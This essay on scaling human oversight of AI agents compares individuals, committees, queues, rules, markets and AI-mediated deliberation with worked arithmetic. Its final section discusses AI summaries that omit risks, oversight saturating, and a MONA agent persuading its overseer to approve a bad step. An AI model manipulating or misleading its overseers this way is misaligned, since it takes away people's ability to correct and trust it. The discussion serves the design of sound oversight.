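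*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that earlier studies had found an operator could handle 8 to 12 robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a November 2021 field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One commander in a virtual-reality headset sent a much larger swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town to find and secure a target. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

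The commander could manage this many because one command went to a whole group. For example, he could order a survey of a building, and software would pick suitable vehicles nearby. If a planner can brief ten AI workers with one five-minute instruction, she spends half a minute on each, and her fan-out rises from 13 to 121. The team had also written the mission plans beforehand and tested them in simulation, so the commander could start a whole phase at once and then adjust it.

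Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and voice, and 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload. Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions. ZME Science reports that overload often came from devising new tactics or reassigning tasks, rather than from the number of robots. If so, the commander could easily supervise a hundred machines that were following a plan, but found it hard to change the plan while the machines were moving.

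The exercise had only two commanders, both of whom had worked on the project for four years. Other people changed the batteries and watched for accidents. Some workload figures came from a model because sensors were missing or had failed. The exercise is still good evidence that one person can direct a hundred workers if a team has done most of the planning in advance.

### Which question to answer first

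Planners can also save time by having workers interrupt them less. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents is mainly a problem of allocating attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, several agents share one human, and each agent lacks one piece of information. An agent can search the records, ask the human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The human is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

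An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a human for direction sooner than an agent with none, because the human can answer while the agent works. A manager who judges agents by how rarely they ask may therefore choose the wrong ones.

No method of scoring questions one at a time can always put them in the best order. In one example, question A is urgent, but the agent asking it has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Question B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two questions, the human should answer A first. But if there is also a question C that only the human can answer, the human should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the human free for C.

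Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing one human. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18 to 31% below that of three simple rules for when to ask the human. The cost of always asking was 6% above the best policy's when the human was always free, and 60% above it when the human was free a quarter of the time.

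A committee that meets for an hour a week is available much less often than that, so its workers would need to be even more selective. But the model doesn't fit committees very well, because a committee can settle several questions in one meeting. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess.

### Communication links and hierarchies

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why big groups are slow. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to one another, so five people form 10 pairs and eleven form 55. If each pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each member of a group of eleven spends two and a half hours a week talking. In a group of 81, each member spends half of a 40-hour week talking, and adding an 82nd member would reduce the total time the group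 has left for work.

If each of the 81 people except the boss reports to one other person, the hierarchy needs 80 links instead of 3,240. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains how such an organisation uses its experts. Under what managers call management by exception, most workers learn to solve the common problems and pass on only the ones they can't solve, so the experts spend their time on rare, difficult cases.

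Delegation could make a slow committee much more useful. One person directing 13 workers makes 12 decisions an hour, while the committee makes one. If individuals refer only one decision in a hundred to the committee, it can keep up with about eight of them, who together direct about a hundred workers.

The weakness is that someone lower down has to recognise an exception. The copy of Hugh who left out the port's need for a taller bridge didn't know it mattered. Organisations may also set the threshold to suit their staffing instead of the risk. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust when its customer-service agents refer a case to a person, based on how many staff are available. This keeps the queue short, but the cases that no longer reach a person are as risky as before.

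AI may also change who belongs at the top of a firm. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. When autonomous AI is fairly basic, it takes over routine work and people move to harder problems. When it is advanced, people move back towards routine work because the AI is better at the exceptions. A firm that kept people in charge of planning as a safety measure would then give up some output.

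### When the better plan is worth the wait

Suppose that one person chooses a good subgoal 60% of the time and an eleven-person committee 75% of the time, as in the earlier Condorcet example. The person sets 12 subgoals an hour, of which 7.2 are good on average. The committee sets one an hour, for an average of 0.75 good subgoals. If its eleven members worked separately, each with 13 workers, they would set about 79 good subgoals an hour.

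The committee therefore does much worse than one person if it decides every one-hour task. (Blinder and Morgan found that groups needed no more evidence than individuals, but this comparison counts hours.) Longer tasks narrow the gap because the workers spend less of their time waiting. With 13 workers, the committee matches one person when each task lasts a little over ten hours, though it still uses far more human labour.

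Slow decisions are also worthwhile when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose a good subgoal gains one point and a bad one loses two. The person then loses an average of 0.2 points per task (0.6 − 0.8), or 2.4 points an hour at her faster pace, while the committee gains 0.25 points an hour. The committee's speed hardly matters in this case, because the person would do better by doing nothing.

The committee can also do well in layered planning, where it sets the overall direction and individuals choose the steps. Suppose a subgoal is useful only if both it and the week's direction are good. One person who spends five minutes choosing a direction has time for about 479 subgoals in the rest of a 40-hour week. About 287 of them are good in themselves, and with a 60% chance that the direction is good, she can expect about 172 to be useful.

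If the committee chooses the direction in an hour, she has time for 468 subgoals and can expect 211 useful ones, 22% more than she would get alone. The committee could deliberate for eight hours, with all the workers idle, and still do about as well as she would alone.

This ignores the time of the other ten members. But if all eleven direct workers of their own, each gives up one hour for the meeting and can expect the same 22% gain. The main disadvantage is that they all follow one direction, so there is a 25% chance that nobody does anything useful that week. If they chose separately and their errors were independent, they would almost never all be wrong. A cautious committee might therefore choose two or three directions and divide the workers between them.

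The gain is also smaller if the members tend to make the same mistakes. If eleven members are equivalent to only three independent voters, the committee picks a good direction about 65% of the time, and the expected gain falls to about 6%. The committee would then do worse than one person if it deliberated for more than three hours.

### Queues of approved tasks

A committee can approve tasks in advance so that workers can start a new task as soon as they finish one, without waiting for a decision. For example, a committee that takes a week to make decisions can keep 13 workers busy by approving 520 one-hour tasks in advance for each 40-hour week.

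However, a queue can't make up for a committee that approves too few tasks. If the workers finish 13 tasks an hour and the committee approves one, a queue of 100 runs out in just over eight hours. After that, only one worker is busy at any time.

A test result or a budget change can also make a queued task pointless after the committee has approved it. Suppose 75% of the tasks in a weekly batch are good at the start, and 1% of the good tasks still waiting become pointless every hour. On average, about 62% of tasks are still good when workers reach them, hardly better than the 60% that one person achieves by deciding on the spot. If 2% become pointless every hour, the figure is 52%, so the committee does worse than that person despite its better judgment.

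Tasks that depend on the previous task's result are even harder to queue. The committee can write conditional instructions, such as what to do if a test fails, but the number of instructions grows quickly. If each task has three possible outcomes, a complete plan for five tasks in a row needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 decisions, and the worker will use only five of them. Queues work best for large numbers of unrelated tasks, such as the implications in the Equational Theories Project.

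### Ways to speed up an institution

A committee can work faster by writing rules instead of deciding cases. If it spends ten hours writing a rule that settles 200 subgoals, that is three minutes per subgoal, less than one person would need to decide each one.

People who use AI agents already do something similar with "skills", which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. Johnston and colleagues report that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in June. A team can share its skills, so an agent can use one even when the people who wrote it are unavailable.

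Rules can also limit what an agent may do. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for engineering and operations, in which AI models propose actions and a separate program checks each consequential one against hard limits before it takes effect. The check is fast because nobody has to meet. But it suits problems where people can state the limits exactly, such as keeping two aircraft apart. A committee would struggle to write such a rule for choosing promising research.

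The committee can delegate decisions that rules don't cover, for example by letting one member approve anything that costs less than a set amount and is easy to undo. The World chess team delegated informally when it followed Irina Krush for forty moves, and it had no quick way to withdraw its trust when she made a mistake.

Markets are slower than they look. A price is always available, but somebody has to trade on each question. The markets at Koch needed roughly 45 minutes of labour each, so twelve subgoals an hour would take nine people trading full time, and more if each option needed its own market. This is much less labour than the committee's eleven person-hours per subgoal, but nine times as much as one person's five minutes. AI traders could do it almost instantly, though the price would then no longer be a human judgment.

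AI can also speed up discussion. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statements that do best in a simulated election. The members criticise the winner, and the language model revises it.

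In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. The results held up in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. Because everyone writes at once, the method avoids most of the 55 conversations that eleven people might otherwise need.

However, the study measured whether people agreed, and political questions often have no correct answer to compare with. Members of each mock grant panel also came to agree with one another, but not with the other panels. A mediator that looks for common ground might also drop an objection raised by one member, even if only she knows about the problem. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements did take account of dissenting views, but nobody has shown that this leads to better plans.

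If AI mediation cut the time per decision from an hour to 15 minutes without making the decisions worse, the committee would still be too slow for hour-long tasks, but it would match one person on tasks of about two and a half hours rather than ten hours.

| Who decides, and how | Time per decision | Good subgoals per hour | Task length at which the committee catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 minutes | 7.2 | – |
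| Committee, ordinary meeting | 60 minutes | 0.75 | About 10 hours |
| Committee, AI-mediated | 15 minutes | 3 | About 2.5 hours |
| Committee, separate votes without a meeting | 5 minutes | 9 | Always ahead |

*An invented example with 13 workers. The third column assumes hourly tasks, and the table ignores the cost of the members' time.*

The last row describes members who vote at the same time without talking, as the silent committees did in the Bank of England's experiment. They set 25% more good subgoals than one person would, but this takes the full attention of eleven people. If they worked separately, with 143 workers between them, they would set almost nine times as many. Voting together makes sense when workers are scarce or mistakes do serious damage. If AI labour is cheap and mistakes are easy to undo, the members should work separately.

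### Whether people are still planning

Most of these methods save human time by giving more of the work to AI. A committee that reads a two-page summary of a 200-page record knows only what the summariser included. If AI also drafts the options and decides which questions people see, it may be doing most of the planning, even when the committee votes on everything.

Drexler answers that people still make the choice, and that choosing between drafts can be a powerful form of control. Executives already work this way, since few of them write the plans they approve. This is a good reply when the options really differ and the committee can tell which is better. It is weaker when every draft comes from the same model and leaves out the same risk, or when people have too many decisions to make. Reid and colleagues describe the latter problem as oversight that saturates before humans can intervene.

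A worker should not write the summary of its own proposal, because even a MONA agent can gain by persuading its overseer to approve a bad step. A separate model could write it, preferably one from a different developer.

The committee can also check the summaries itself. Spending an extra hour reading the full record behind one decision in twenty adds an average of three minutes per decision. But if one summary in ten is misleading, the committee will catch one only about every 200 decisions, or once in 60 hours of AI-mediated meetings. Random checks are too slow to protect against a single serious mistake, so the committee should read the full record whenever a decision would be hard to undo.
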